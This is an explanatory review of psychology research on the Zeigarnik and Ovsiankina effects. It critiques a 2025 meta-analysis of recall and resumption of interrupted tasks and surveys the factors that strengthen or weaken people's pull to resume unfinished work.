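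When the message appeared mid-round, 89 per cent of players in the first experiment and 68 per cent in the second clicked to continue. In the third, the rate across all messages was 71 per cent. The average, weighted by the number of players, is 74 per cent, which is the resumption rate Ghibellini and Meier report.

Players who clicked preferred to override the request to wait and return to the game sooner. This resembles Ovsiankina's result, but the 26 per cent who let the timer run did not abandon the game, since they went back to it anyway when the countdown ended. Ovsiankina's participants had a free moment to do as they pleased, and those who didn't resume left the task unfinished. Birk and colleagues call the click a measure of initiative, and they used it mainly to compare people who find it easy to get going with people who tend to hesitate.

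The click rate also depended on the countdown, falling from 92 per cent with a 60-second wait to 70 per cent with a 10-second one across both kinds of message. With the shorter wait, players had less time to click and less to gain by clicking, although the interrupted round was just as unfinished. Birk and colleagues had shortened the wait because nearly everyone had clicked in the first experiment and they wanted more variation.

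If people clicked because a round was unfinished, they should have clicked more often during a round than after one. In the first experiment, they clicked slightly less often during a round (89 against 94 per cent). The gap in the second was similar (68 against 72 per cent) but could be due to chance. Birk and colleagues suggest that an interruption in mid-task makes it harder to act. They may be right, but simple impatience would explain the high rates in both situations. For half the players in these two experiments, the message after a round came at the end of the game, when clicking only got them to a questionnaire sooner.

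The study is also not a good test of whether people resist a forced interruption. The message asked players to wait but also gave them the option not to, so nobody had to disobey. Ovsiankina came much closer to testing this when she forbade people to finish their tasks. About 12 per cent refused to stop, and most of the rest argued or hurried before they gave in. After her ordinary open interruptions, 3.5 per cent refused. She was right to count resisting an interruption separately from returning to the task, since someone can put a task down without protest and pick it up again as soon as the experimenter looks away.

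## What does the 2025 meta-analysis show, and how firm is it?

Ghibellini and Meier found that people recall interrupted tasks about as often as completed ones and resume interrupted tasks about two thirds of the time. The recall result rests on 38 publications and the resumption result on 21, and no single study changes either average much. But most resumption experiments have no control group, so the resumption rate doesn't show how often people went back because the task was unfinished.

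### Which studies they pooled

In July 2025, Ghibellini and Meier published a meta-analysis, a study that combines the numerical results of earlier ones. In September 2023, they had searched two psychology databases, PsycInfo and PSYINDEX, for the names of the two effects and for the phrases "interrupted task" and "unfinished task". They found 1,349 different publications, read 124 of them in full and kept 59. Of these, 38 measured recall, 20 measured resumption, and one, Rösler's study of schoolchildren, measured both.

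To qualify, a study had to use both interrupted and finished tasks and report numerical results. It had to measure either free recall, in which people name the tasks without prompts, or resumption that the experimenter did not force. It also had to be available in English, German or French and give enough detail to calculate the scores.

Ghibellini did almost all of the selection alone. A second person independently judged a random sample of 60 publications and agreed with him on every one. This agreement is limited evidence that the selection was reliable, because only about one publication in eleven passed the first stage. The sample therefore probably contained five or six publications that passed and more than 50 that did not, many of them easy to reject.

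The 38 publications behind the main recall figure don't include Marrow's 1938 study, the best-known successful replication, or Pachauri's 1935 equal-time experiments. Ghibellini and Meier don't give a reason for these two omissions, but they report that many studies gave too little data or were unavailable. Adding Marrow's 30 students, whose ratio was 1.77, would raise the pooled ratio only from 0.99 to 1.00.

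Ghibellini and Meier weighted the results by sample size. If 100 people in one study resume 60 per cent of the time and 300 people in another resume 80 per cent of the time, the weighted average is 75 per cent, while the unweighted average is 70. They averaged first across the conditions within each publication and then across publications, weighting both times.

The pooled figures are averages across conditions, and many experimenters were deliberately trying to raise or lower recall or resumption. The averages therefore depend on the mix of conditions psychologists happened to choose, which may not resemble any ordinary situation.

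### Three ways to score recall

Ghibellini and Meier scored recall in three ways, and the choice of score can reverse the result. They give an example with two people who each do 16 tasks, eight of them interrupted.

| | Interrupted tasks recalled | Completed tasks recalled | Recall ratio | Interrupted tasks as a share of all recalled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person A | 8 | 4 | 2.0 | 66.7% |
| Person B | 4 | 8 | 0.5 | 33.3% |

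Together they recalled 12 interrupted tasks and 12 completed ones, so there is no difference overall. Zeigarnik averaged the individual recall ratios, and Ghibellini and Meier call the result the mean ratio. Here it is (2.0 + 0.5) ÷ 2 = 1.25, an apparent advantage of 25 per cent for interrupted tasks.

The mean ratio is misleading because a recall ratio can rise far above 1 but cannot fall below 0. A person who recalls seven interrupted tasks and one completed task has a ratio of 7. It would take twelve people with a ratio of 0.5 to bring the average down to 1.

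A better method is to average the numbers of tasks before dividing. Persons A and B recalled an average of six interrupted and six completed tasks, so their ratio of means is 6 ÷ 6 = 1. Most of the publications report this ratio or give enough data to calculate it.

Marrow proposed measuring the share of a person's recalled tasks that had been interrupted. For A and B this share averages 50 per cent, which again correctly indicates no difference. Ghibellini and Meier recommend this score because it treats the two kinds of task symmetrically. The ratio of means solves the problem within a study but not when we average across studies, since ratios of 2 in one study and 0.5 in another still average 1.25.

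The choice between these two averages changes the result in real data too. Van Bergen's 220 participants have a mean ratio of 1.10 but a ratio of means of 0.89, so the same people appear to remember interrupted tasks either 10 per cent better or 11 per cent worse. Zeigarnik's ratio falls from 1.90 to 1.61, so her scoring method exaggerated the difference she found but did not create it.

### The pooled recall results

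| Score | Publications | Pooled result | Result if there were no difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 7 | 1.13 | 1 |
| Ratio of means | 38 | 0.99 | 1 |
| Share of interrupted tasks | 14 | 49.43% | 50% |
| Effect size | 8 | 0.15 | 0 |

The ratio of means is the most useful result because it covers by far the most studies. It stays at 0.99 when Ghibellini and Meier exclude Zeigarnik's data. The mean ratio of 1.13 is based on only seven publications and uses the scoring method that favours interrupted tasks.

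Without Zeigarnik's data, the share of recalled tasks that had been interrupted falls to 49.16 per cent. Ghibellini and Meier describe this as a memory disadvantage for finished tasks, which must be a mistake, since a share below 50 per cent means people recalled fewer interrupted tasks than finished ones. The figure is also less than one percentage point from 50, which is too small a difference to call a disadvantage for either kind of task.

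The effect size is the average difference between the numbers of interrupted and completed tasks people recalled, divided by the standard deviation of that difference, which measures how much it varies from person to person. For example, if the standard deviation were two tasks, an effect size of 0.15 would mean that people recalled an average of 0.3 more interrupted tasks than completed ones. An effect size of 0.2 is commonly considered small.

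The effect size can favour interrupted tasks when the ratio of means does not, because the two are based on different sets of studies. Within a single study they must point the same way, since both depend on whether people recalled more interrupted or more completed tasks on average. But Ghibellini and Meier could calculate the effect size for only eight publications, including Zeigarnik's experiment. Her 32 participants are less than 1 per cent of the people behind the ratio of means, but a larger share of those behind the effect size.

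Effect sizes also give more weight to differences that are consistent from person to person. Suppose that people in one study recall one more interrupted task on average, with a standard deviation of 1, and people in another study of the same size recall one fewer, with a standard deviation of 4. The differences average zero, but the effect sizes, 1 and −0.25, average almost 0.4. The 0.15 figure is therefore weak evidence for a general advantage.

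### How firm is the recall result?

The pooled ratio of 0.99 would be about 1.03 without one large study. In 1972, Raffini and Rosemier tested 624 students, about one in six of all the participants, using a multiple-choice test with 52 questions, and found a ratio of 0.81.

Giving every study equal weight, whatever its size, raises the average to between 1.05 and 1.06. Much of this increase comes from a 1963 experiment by Alan Baddeley, in which 28 members of the military tried to solve anagrams. Anyone who failed to solve an anagram within a minute saw the answer. Participants later recalled almost twice as many answers to unsolved anagrams as to solved ones. But Ghibellini and Meier point out that seeing the answer ended the task, so they think the result can't be compared with the other studies. Without it, the equal-weight average is about 1.03.

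None of these choices produces a ratio close to Zeigarnik's 1.61. In 17 of the 38 publications, the ratio is below 1. The evidence rules out a large general advantage for interrupted tasks, but not an advantage of a few per cent.

Readers can also check the meta-analysis against an earlier draft, which Ghibellini wrote with Meier and included in his doctoral dissertation, *Perceptions and Persistence* (2023). For that draft, they searched only for the names of the effects and covered 43 publications. They later added other phrases to the search, which brought the total to 59.

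| Result | 2023 draft | 2025 article |
|---|---|---|
| Mean ratio | 1.31 | 1.13 |
| Ratio of means | 1.02 | 0.99 |
| Share of interrupted tasks | 51.10% | 49.43% |
| Effect size | 0.04 | 0.15 |
| Ratio in relaxed settings | 1.07 | 1.07 |
| Ratio in neutral settings | 1.19 | 0.96 |
| Ratio in achievement settings | 1.04 | 0.88 |
| Resumption rate | 69.25% | 67.00% |

The ratio of means and the resumption rate hardly changed between the draft and the 2025 article, but the pattern across settings did. In the draft, the ratio was highest in neutral settings, and Ghibellini and Meier suggested that the effect might require some focus on the task. As the self-protection theory predicts, the ratio in the 2025 article is lowest in achievement settings, where experimenters present the tasks as a measure of ability. Each pattern had a plausible explanation, but the order of the settings changed when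 Ghibellini and Meier added more studies. The 2025 figures for settings come from sixteen publications. These figures are a reason to run a direct comparison, with the same tasks and people assigned to settings at random, but not yet a reason to believe that relaxation produces a Zeigarnik effect.

The dissertation also reports a new experiment that tests the result under more uniform conditions. In it, 576 adults played 16 short computer games, and the program interrupted eight of the games when a progress bar reached the middle. Participants then named as many games as they could. For half of the participants, interrupted games lasted 60 seconds and finished games lasted 120 seconds. These participants recalled an average of 5.15 interrupted games and 5.25 finished ones. For the others, every game lasted 120 seconds, and the bar moved more slowly in the interrupted games. They recalled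 an average of 5.16 interrupted games and 5.06 finished ones. Neither difference was statistically significant.

This experiment partly answers the objection that people forget interrupted tasks because they spend less time on them. Ghibellini made the times equal and still found no clear memory advantage for interrupted games. With the two groups combined, the effect size was about 0.01, with a margin of error of about 0.08, so the meta-analysis's 0.15 looks too high for tasks like these. But the games had no natural end, and Ghibellini suspected they were too relaxing for people to care much about finishing.

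### The resumption rate

The pooled resumption rate is 67.00 per cent, or 66.79 per cent without Ovsiankina's original study. The rates in individual publications range from 36 to 100 per cent, and 17 of the 21 are above 50 per cent.

Birk and colleagues' online game, a doubtful test of resumption, contributed 875 of the 3,184 participants, more than a quarter. But leaving it out lowers the average only to about 64.4 per cent, and leaving out any other single study makes less difference. If every publication counts equally, the average is about 67.8 per cent. The median is 67.1 per cent, so a few extreme results don't explain the high average.

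The average is stable, but it combines very different people and procedures. Rickers-Ovsiankina, as Ovsiankina was later known, included people with schizophrenia in a 1937 study and found that they resumed less often. Chorus's 1942 study had nine children, some with a hyperactivity disorder. None of the hyperactive children resumed the task, so the study's overall rate was only 44 per cent. Other studies include conditions in which the experimenter offered a substitute task to reduce resumption. Combining these groups makes the average harder to interpret and may lower it below the rate for healthy people who have no substitute.

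The studies also count different things. Ghibellini and Meier define the resumption rate as the percentage of individuals who resume. This is simple when everyone has one puzzle, but when each person has several interrupted tasks, the rate usually describes tasks or occasions instead. A person who resumes three of six tasks can't be classed as either resuming or not resuming. Counting mere tendencies to resume in Ovsiankina's study matters less, because the study is too small to affect the average much.

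### The missing statistics

Ghibellini and Meier do not report confidence intervals, heterogeneity statistics or tests of publication bias, which meta-analyses usually include. They argue that pooling many participants makes their findings more precise than those of single studies. Pooling often does increase precision, but readers need confidence intervals to see how precise these findings are.

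A confidence interval gives the range of values that fit the data reasonably well. I calculated rough 95 per cent intervals from the published table by treating each publication as a single observation. The interval runs from about 60 to 75 per cent for the average resumption rate, and from about 0.97 to 1.10 for the recall ratio, leaving out Baddeley. These estimates ignore differences in sample size, but they suggest that the average resumption rate in studies of this kind is well above half. The recall data are compatible with no effect or a small one.

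The results of the resumption studies clearly differ by more than chance would produce, even without heterogeneity statistics to measure how much more. For example, the samples behind Rösler's 36 per cent and Katz's 89 per cent are large enough that chance would rarely move either figure by more than about seven points. Most of the gap must come from differences in the children, the tasks or the procedure.

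Results vary so much among the 21 publications that a new study could plausibly find a resumption rate anywhere from about a third to 100 per cent, so the average is a poor guide to the result of any one experiment. When studies differ this much, meta-analysts normally use a method that gives large and small studies more similar weights. Here it would probably change the average little, because weighting all the studies equally raises it by less than one point. The main benefit would be a more realistic measure of the uncertainty.

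Publication bias arises when journals are more likely to publish some results than others. One possible sign of it is that small studies report larger effects than large ones. If journals preferred studies that found a Zeigarnik effect, the unpublished results would be less favourable and the true ratio would be lower than 0.99, so this bias can't explain why the pooled data show no advantage.

The same bias would make the 67 per cent resumption rate too high. The bias may be less serious here than in recall research, because most experimenters were studying what raised or lowered the rate and could publish a difference between conditions even if the overall rate was low. But this is only a guess, and the pooled average doesn't show how many experiments with few resumptions were never published.

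### Is 50 per cent the right comparison?

Ghibellini and Meier write that interrupted tasks are resumed "well above the chance rate of 50%". A chance rate is how often people would resume a task if the interruption had no influence on what they did next. That rate would be 50% if people had to choose between two equally attractive tasks, but most of the experiments did not limit them to such a choice.

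To find the right baseline, an experimenter would need a control group that saw the same materials and had the same amount of free time but never began the task. If 20 per cent of that group took up the task and 67 per cent of interrupted people did, the 47-point difference would measure the effect of having begun it.

The true baseline could be much lower than 50 per cent. Ovsiankina's participants seldom took up tasks they had been shown but not assigned. If that is typical, even Rösler's 36 per cent would be evidence of a strong tendency to resume, and the comparison with 50 per cent would make the Ovsiankina effect look smaller than it is.

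The baseline could also be higher than 50 per cent. In Birk and colleagues' first two experiments, players were slightly more likely to cut short a wait after a round had ended than in the middle of one. The study's pooled rate of 74 per cent seems to show a clear effect when compared with 50 per cent, but it shows none when compared with what the same players did after finishing a round. More than a quarter of the participants in the meta-analysis come from this study.

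Ghibellini and Meier acknowledge that a baseline is hard to calculate because some experimenters left people with nothing to do while others gave them new tasks. They therefore say the pooled rate should be read as "indicative" and not as an absolute measure. They still conclude that the Ovsiankina effect exists, because people resumed interrupted tasks more often than not.

This is a reasonable defence of the average as a summary, but not of the conclusion they draw from it. "More often than not" still compares the resumption rate with 50 per cent, when the relevant comparison is the share of people who would take up the task without having begun it. A resumption rate of 30 per cent would show an effect if that share were close to zero, while even 90 per cent would not if almost everyone would take up the task anyway. The best evidence that interruption matters comes from the few experiments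 with controls, especially Ovsiankina's, but those were small.

### Choosing which games to replay

Ghibellini's dissertation used its computer games to test resumption against a true chance rate. A separate group of 576 adults played the same 16 games, half of which were interrupted, and then chose eight to play again instead of recalling them. People who ignored the interruptions would choose four interrupted games on average.

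When interrupted games had lasted half as long as finished ones, people chose an average of 4.12 interrupted games, or 51.5 per cent of their choices. That is roughly one more interrupted game for every eight people than an even split would give. The result was only just significant on a one-sided test, which looks only for a difference in the predicted direction, and would not have been on the usual two-sided test. When all the games had lasted equally long, people chose an average of 3.80 interrupted games, so they preferred the finished ones.

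A pilot study with another 576 people had found similarly small differences. In the simplest version, 96 people chose an average of 4.19 interrupted games. In the conference poster *Gamifying Intention Memory*, Ghibellini and Meier reported a robust tendency for people to choose interrupted games more often. That is hard to accept, at least for this kind of choice, because the effect reversed in the later experiment.

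Ghibellini suggests that frustration caused the reversal, since people had played the interrupted games for the full two minutes and got only halfway. That is plausible, but curiosity could also explain the small preference in the other condition. People had spent only a minute on those games and may have wanted to see more of them, whether or not they cared about finishing.

The experiment does not contradict the 67 per cent, because it did not measure whether people resumed tasks spontaneously. The program had told players that they could not resume an interrupted game, and they later had to name eight games they would like to play again. They might have behaved differently if the half-finished game had still been on the screen. But the experiment does show why the baseline matters. With a known chance rate and a control for time, it found no general preference for unfinished games, although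 the published resumption rates suggested a large one.

### Since publication

Nobody seems to have published a reanalysis of the 2025 article or a formal reply to it as of December 2026. Ghibellini and Meier have put their data online, so other researchers could calculate the missing statistics without repeating the literature search.

A newer meta-analysis uses the name "Zeigarnik effect" for a different question. Wendsche, Weigelt and Syrek (2026), in *Unfinished work tasks and work-related thoughts during off-job time*, pooled research on unfinished work and people's thoughts about work in their free time. A link between the two would not contradict the recall ratio of 0.99, because someone can think about an unfinished report all evening without being any better at listing the day's tasks. It would be more relevant to Lewin's assumption that an unfulfilled intention keeps a person thinking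 about the activity that leads to the goal.

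## What strengthens, weakens or ends the pull to resume?

The surest way to weaken the pull to resume is to give people another task that serves the same purpose. In several experiments, a suitable substitute cut the resumption rate by half or more. Praise, payment and the threat of a loss also seem to matter, but the evidence for each comes from only one or two studies. These experiments compare resumption between conditions, so they largely avoid the missing-baseline problem.

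### Substitute tasks

In a 1933 study, Kate Lissner, another of Lewin's students, interrupted people and had them complete a second task before they could return to the first. According to van Bergen, they resumed the first task in 66 per cent of cases after an easy second task and 33 per cent after a difficult one, compared with 85 per cent in a control experiment. Lissner measured the second task's value as a substitute by dividing the resumption rate without it by the rate with it. Easy tasks score 1.3 (85 ÷ 66) and difficult ones 2.6 (85 ÷ 33). A score of 1 would mean that the second task made no difference.

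Substitutes also worked better when they resembled the original task. For Lissner, this meant resembling it in what the person wanted from the task. Gollwitzer and Liu, in *Wiederaufnahme* ("Resumption"), give the example of someone who has to stop translating an English text. Translating a French text will do instead if they wanted to show a talent for languages, but not if they wanted to use their English. Difficult substitutes worked better than easy ones only when the substitute served the same goal as the original task.

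Lissner's resumption percentages include people who didn't finish the task. Nowlis, in *The Influence of Success and Failure on the Resumption of an Interrupted Task*, examined one group with a resumption rate of 43 per cent and found that nobody in it had finished. In 29 per cent of cases people did something else with the materials, and in 14 per cent they returned to the task only in thought. If the control group mostly finished their tasks, the substitutes worked even better than Lissner's figures suggest.

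Nowlis's own experiment, published in 1941, is a cleaner test. She had Yale students work eight small balls into a cogwheel puzzle and interrupted them after the sixth. They then completed a jigsaw puzzle, and she left them free for two minutes while she wrote. Of the 20 who heard no comment on either puzzle, 25 per cent went back to the cogwheel and finished it, and another 15 per cent went back but gave up. Instead of the jigsaw, she had 20 other students go downstairs and copy references onto a blackboard, which took about as long on average but had nothing to do with puzzles. Of these, 70 per cent resumed the cogwheel. The jigsaw therefore reduced resumption because of the kind of task it was, not because of the time it took.

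Her results also show that the meta-analysis's 71 per cent resumption rate for her 180 main participants overstates how many resumed spontaneously. Only 34 per cent resumed unasked and finished, and another 16 per cent resumed but stopped early. The rate also includes 21 per cent who chose the cogwheel only when she asked them to pick one of the two puzzles. Leaving them out would lower the pooled rate of 67 per cent by about one point.

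Substitutes can also weaken children's pull to resume. In a study by Kopke, a second task reduced resumption from 79 to 33 per cent among children aged seven and eight, but only from 100 to 94 per cent among children with intellectual disabilities. (Gollwitzer and Liu give slightly different figures.) Lewin concluded that the children with intellectual disabilities had unusually rigid tension systems. Van Bergen objected that the same logic would make most of Ovsiankina's students rigid, since they had also resumed nearly everything. Rethlingshafer later found no such difference between the two groups of children, so only Kopke's result for the seven- and eight-year-olds fits the other evidence.

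Finishing a nearly identical task may not end the pull to resume if the person sees it as a different job. Adler interrupted children aged 7 to 10 and then had them finish a second, identical task. Children who were interrupted while building a house for Mary and then finished one for Johnny still tended to go back to Mary's. When the instructions stressed house-building itself, finishing the second house was enough for the older children but not the younger ones.

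### When substitutes fail

Henle's fifteen experiments with American students, published in 1942, show how sensitive substitution can be to conditions. In preliminary trials, 52 per cent resumed the interrupted task after doing a similar one, compared with over 90 per cent who had no similar task. Henle then used an idea from perception research to predict when one task would replace another. Two similar shapes look like a pair when the shapes around them are different, but not when they are all alike. Likewise, she expected two similar tasks to form a pair in a mixed series, so that finishing the second would satisfy the wish to finish the first, but not in a series of similar tasks.

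The prediction failed at first, because most people resumed in both kinds of series. Henle suspected that her tasks were too attractive, and further experiments supported this. The more people liked the tasks, the less readily one substituted for another. Substitution also failed when people had just succeeded at earlier tasks. When Henle used moderately attractive tasks and prevented these earlier successes, 44 per cent resumed in the mixed series and 94 per cent in the uniform one.

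That is a large difference, but Henle found the conditions that produced it only after the first attempts had failed. She also excluded 34 of her 275 participants because they were tired of the tasks, felt unable to do them or didn't follow the conditions. Her results are good evidence that a substitute task can weaken the pull to resume, and that people are less willing to accept a substitute for a task they like. Her theory of pairs needs a replication with the conditions fixed beforehand.

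### Does telling or thinking count as finishing?

Wera Mahler, also in Lewin's group, asked how real a substitute for finishing a task has to be to weaken the pull to resume. She took the idea from a colleague's experiments, in which people who had failed to throw a wooden ring over a distant bottle sometimes tossed it onto a coat hook as they left. In her 1933 study, people began a task, such as making a picture of a tower from mosaic stones or solving an arithmetic problem on paper. She interrupted them and let them finish in a reduced form, by drawing the rest of the tower, describing it or working out the answer in their heads, then gave them a chance to resume the original task.

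When the task was to make something, describing or imagining the result did not remove the pull to resume, and people went straight back to work. When the task was to solve a problem, saying the answer aloud was enough. People who only thought of the answer were usually dissatisfied until they told the experimenter, which Mahler called creating a social fact. If they could check the answer on a sheet, telling the experimenter added little, unless they saw the problem as a test of intelligence and so wanted somebody to know they had solved it.

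Gollwitzer found something similar in 1986 with a much larger goal. He reminded medical students of how much they still lacked as doctors, then gave them 45 short medical problems to work on for as long as they liked. After the third problem, a woman secretly working with him came in, pretending it was a mistake. With some students, she left at once. With others, she looked through their answers and said they must be medics, or that they must be psychologists. The students she called medics stopped working soonest. Gollwitzer measured how long students persisted, not whether they resumed, but the result supports Mahler's view that other people's recognition can make a goal feel closer.

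### Praise and competence

Nowlis found that praising people's work on a substitute task made them more likely to return to the interrupted one. Among men she had interrupted without comment, 75 per cent resumed and finished the cogwheel after she praised their work on the jigsaw, compared with 40 per cent after criticism and 25 per cent after no comment. Across all nine of her groups, the rates were 52 per cent after praise, 23 per cent after criticism and 28 per cent after no comment. Praise seems to have cancelled the effect of the substitute altogether, whereas it should have strengthened that effect if success at one task satisfied the wish to succeed at another.

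This is hard to reconcile with Lissner's finding that difficult substitutes work best. Gollwitzer and Liu explain her finding by saying that success at a hard task satisfies the goal more fully. Praise may have made people confident enough to try the first puzzle again. That is more likely than praise making the jigsaw seem easy, and therefore a poor substitute, because 70 per cent of the men in the praised group called the jigsaw the easier puzzle, compared with 75 per cent of those who heard no comment.

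Comments on the interrupted task had no clear effect. Across all the groups, 30 per cent of the men resumed and finished it after praise, 27 per cent after criticism and 47 per cent after neither. But when Nowlis said nothing about the jigsaw, the figures were 40 per cent after praise, 20 per cent after criticism and 25 per cent after neither. With 20 men in each group, these differences are too unstable to interpret.

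Reeve, Cole and Olson (1986) used competition to give students a sense of competence. The students worked on five puzzles and ran out of time on some. The experimenters let some students beat a competitor, arranged for others to lose and gave a third group no competitor. Ghibellini and Meier list an average resumption rate of 63 per cent for the 181 students and report that winning made students more likely to resume. This finding agrees with Ovsiankina's observation that ambitious people returned to tasks that promised success and avoided those they expected to fail. Prentice concluded from that observation in 1944 that nobody could predict resumption well without knowing what leads people to expect success.

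Reeve and his colleagues also tried to separate the wish to finish from enjoyment. They measured whether people resumed a puzzle and, as a sign of interest, how long they spent on it afterwards. Winning increased the time spent more than it increased resumption. The two measures partly overlap, since anyone who doesn't resume a puzzle spends no further time on it. People also kept playing with puzzles they had already solved, which is better evidence for the distinction because nothing was left to finish. In an experiment with enjoyable tasks, some people may therefore resume because they enjoy the task.

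### Payment

McGraw and Fiala (1982) interrupted 40 students who were working on a jigsaw puzzle. Some knew they would be paid for taking part, and the others had heard nothing about payment. Expecting payment noticeably lowered the resumption rate. Ghibellini and Meier report only the average rate for the two conditions, 72.7 per cent. If the groups were the same size, at least 45 per cent of the paid students must have resumed.

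McGraw and Fiala argue that payment replaced the goal of finishing the puzzle with the goal of taking part in the study, so once the students had taken part, they had no further reason to finish. The students were not paid for completing the puzzle. Paying them for that might well have had the opposite effect.

Nowlis paid half of her main participants fifty cents, while the other half came to meet a course requirement, and she saw no difference in how they behaved. A few of the paid men even started to leave without their money. This doesn't contradict McGraw and Fiala's result, because neither group had come purely out of interest. It only suggests that money weakens the pull to resume no more than a course requirement does.

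### Gains, losses and personality

The way experimenters describe a reward may also affect whether people resume a task. Liberman, Idson and colleagues (1999), in *Promotion and prevention choices between stability and change*, compared people seeking a gain with people guarding against a loss. In their first experiment, some participants earned points for completing a task and others lost points for failing to complete it. Participants were better off finishing under either rule. After an interruption, they chose between the old task and a substitute, and those who stood to lose points chose the old task more often than those who stood to earn them. The average resumption rate over both conditions was 63 per cent among the 351 students.

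Guarding against loss may not strengthen the pull towards unfinished work in particular. Liberman and colleagues also let people choose between an object they already had and a different one, and those guarding against loss again preferred to keep what they had. A general reluctance to switch would explain both results. Five studies supported the pattern, some by changing the instructions and others by measuring people's lasting dispositions, so it is one of the better-tested findings in this area.

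Birk and colleagues used their online game to compare action-oriented people, who get going easily, with state-oriented people, who tend to hesitate. Players clicked about as often after a finished round as during an unfinished one, so a difference between the two types would reflect initiative rather than a stronger pull toward unfinished work.

### The task and how near it is to completion

A 1939 experiment gave firmer support to Ovsiankina's finding that people mainly want to finish work they began themselves. Adler and Kounin showed 22 children aged four and five two identical toy houses. One already had part of a garden and fence, and the children built a garden around the other. When the two gardens were about equally complete, the experimenter interrupted the children and had them stuff a toy elephant. They could then play with whatever they liked. Twenty went back to their own house,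 18 of them at once, while only six later completed the other one. The comparison is unusually well controlled because both houses were equally unfinished and within the children's reach.

Ovsiankina found that people resumed tasks with a definite end product more often than continuous ones, such as shading a pattern. She thought this was because someone who stops in the middle of a continuous task can tell themselves they have more or less finished. According to Gollwitzer and Liu, a 1949 study by Torrey confirmed the finding.

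The evidence that the pull to resume grows as a task nears its end is poor. Katz interrupted preschool children at four different stages. They resumed 93 per cent of the time when she stopped them near the beginning, 91 per cent near the middle, 93 per cent about three quarters of the way through and 81 per cent near the end. Katz thought the final drop was statistically significant, but Van Bergen doubted this because most of the children took part three times and Katz treated each occasion as independent. Ovsiankina's adults resumed slightly less often when interrupted just after the middle than at the beginning or the end. Nowlis cited both studies as evidence that the pull is strongest at the very start and just before completion, but Katz's children resumed least often when stopped near the end.

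Whether people resume a task may depend more on how finished it feels than on how finished it is. In a 1991 experiment, Liu and Gollwitzer interrupted people and asked some to think about what made their work so far seem complete, and others to think about what made it seem incomplete. The second group was more willing to resume. Being reminded of the task can't explain the difference, because both groups were thinking about it. Two other groups, one thinking about the advantages of finishing and one about the disadvantages, did not differ from each other in their willingness to resume.

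### What ends the pull short of completion?

Time alone weakens the pull to resume slowly. In Nowlis's control groups, eight of ten students resumed after one minute, eight of ten after five and six of ten after fifteen. Ovsiankina's interruptions lasted up to an hour, and the longer ones reduced resumption only a little. Zeigarnik noticed that some children asked to go back to a task two or three days later.

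A more urgent need can suppress the pull. In 1938, Freeman had 20 men drink a litre of water and gave them a test of hand-eye coordination, which he interrupted when they could hardly wait any longer to urinate. Only three fully resumed, twelve made a feeble attempt and five did nothing. After they had relieved themselves, he repeated the test, and twelve fully resumed, six made a feeble attempt and two did nothing. Ovsiankina found that fear of failure, hurt feelings and hurry can also suppress resumption. In all these cases, people may still want to finish the task and could resume it later.

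Thinking about a new task may weaken the pull to resume more than completing a substitute does. After the interruption, Liu and Gollwitzer asked one further group to consider which new task to choose, and another to plan how to carry out a new task they had already chosen. These two groups were the least willing in the experiment to resume. They had not completed a substitute, so the quasi-need should have been as strong as ever. Gollwitzer and Liu concluded that the strength of a quasi-need can't by itself predict which of two unfinished tasks a person will take up.

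The pull might also end when someone else finishes the task. In *An Experimental Study of the Role of the Ego in Work*, Lewis and Franklin found that people recalled tasks a partner had completed as often as tasks they had completed themselves. Lewis and Franklin took this to mean that a partner's work can release the tension. But in most experiments, people recall tasks that nobody finished as often as tasks they completed, so this result is weak evidence about the pull to resume.

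Many popular articles recommend making a plan for the unfinished task. The Psychologist's *Z is for… Zeigarnik effect* (2019) cites Masicampo and Baumeister (2011) for the advice that a specific plan helps people stop thinking about what they still have to do. That study measured intrusive thoughts about an unfulfilled goal and the goal's interference with other activities, but not whether people resumed the task. A 2015 study by Smit offers related support, though it was not a replication. People who were highly involved in their jobs found it easier to let go of work in the evening if they had planned where, when and how they would tackle what was unfinished.

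Planning may let people put a task out of their minds for a while and still make them more likely to finish it. In 1990, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked students about projects they meant to complete over the Christmas holidays. Those who had decided when and where to work on a project completed it twice as often as those who had not. The students with plans may simply have been keener, but a second study addressed this by asking a randomly chosen half of the students to make such plans. Gollwitzer and Liu report that planning again doubled the completion rate. The effect was equally strong for projects the students had already started and those they had not.

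| Condition | Effect on resumption | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Completing a substitute that serves the same goal | Lowers it | Fairly strong: large drops in several studies, though not for very attractive tasks |
| Telling someone the answer | Lowers it for problems, but not for things to be made | Weak: one early study of resumption |
| Praise for another task | Raises it | Moderate: a clear result in one study and a similar one in another |
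| Beating a competitor | Raises it | Weak: one study |
| Expecting payment for taking part | Lowers it | Weak: one study of 40 students |
| Guarding against a loss | Raises it | Moderate: a consistent pattern, but perhaps a general reluctance to switch |
| Action orientation | Unclear | Weak: the test did not isolate unfinished work |
| Having begun the task oneself | Raises it | Fairly strong: small samples, but good controls and a large difference |
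| A definite end product | Raises it | Moderate: two studies agree |
| Closeness to completion | No clear effect | Weak: two studies disagree |
| Delay of up to an hour | Lowers it slightly, if at all | Weak: small groups |
| An urgent bodily need | Lowers it | Weak: one study of 20 men |
| Choosing or planning a new task | Lowers it | Weak: one study |
| A specific plan for the unfinished task | Probably raises it | Moderate for completion; not tested on spontaneous resumption |

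## Why would people return to tasks they remember no better?

Someone asked to list the morning's tasks has to recall each one with almost no help, while someone who comes across a half-finished puzzle only has to recognise it and want to carry on. So people can reliably resume interrupted tasks without being better at listing them than finished ones. The most promising explanation is that an intention fades like any other memory until something in the situation brings it back to mind. This explains how people remember to resume a task better than it explains why they want to.

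Activation and intrusive thoughts are easy to confuse with recall and resumption. Activation is how ready a memory is for use, which psychologists infer from how quickly people respond to related words. An intrusive thought comes to mind unintentionally, often when the person can't act on it. Someone who means to post a letter might recognise the word "stamp" a fraction of a second faster than usual without thinking about the letter, and might still walk past the postbox.

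### What the split does to Lewin's theory

Lewin derived both effects from the same leftover tension, so the failure of the memory effect counts against his theory. A defender can drop the assumption that tension affects thought as well as action, but then the main evidence for the tension is the resumption it was meant to explain. The substitution experiments offer some independent support, but other theories can explain them too, since people who already have what they wanted have less reason to go back.

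Another defence is that the request to list the tasks creates its own quasi-need, which masks the leftover tension. Zeigarnik found some support for this. Participants who named their tasks casually favoured the interrupted ones more than participants who treated the request as a memory test. Van Bergen reanalysed the scores of these 18 people and found that the difference narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.055). But the defence still predicts that people will remember interrupted tasks better, only by a smaller margin.

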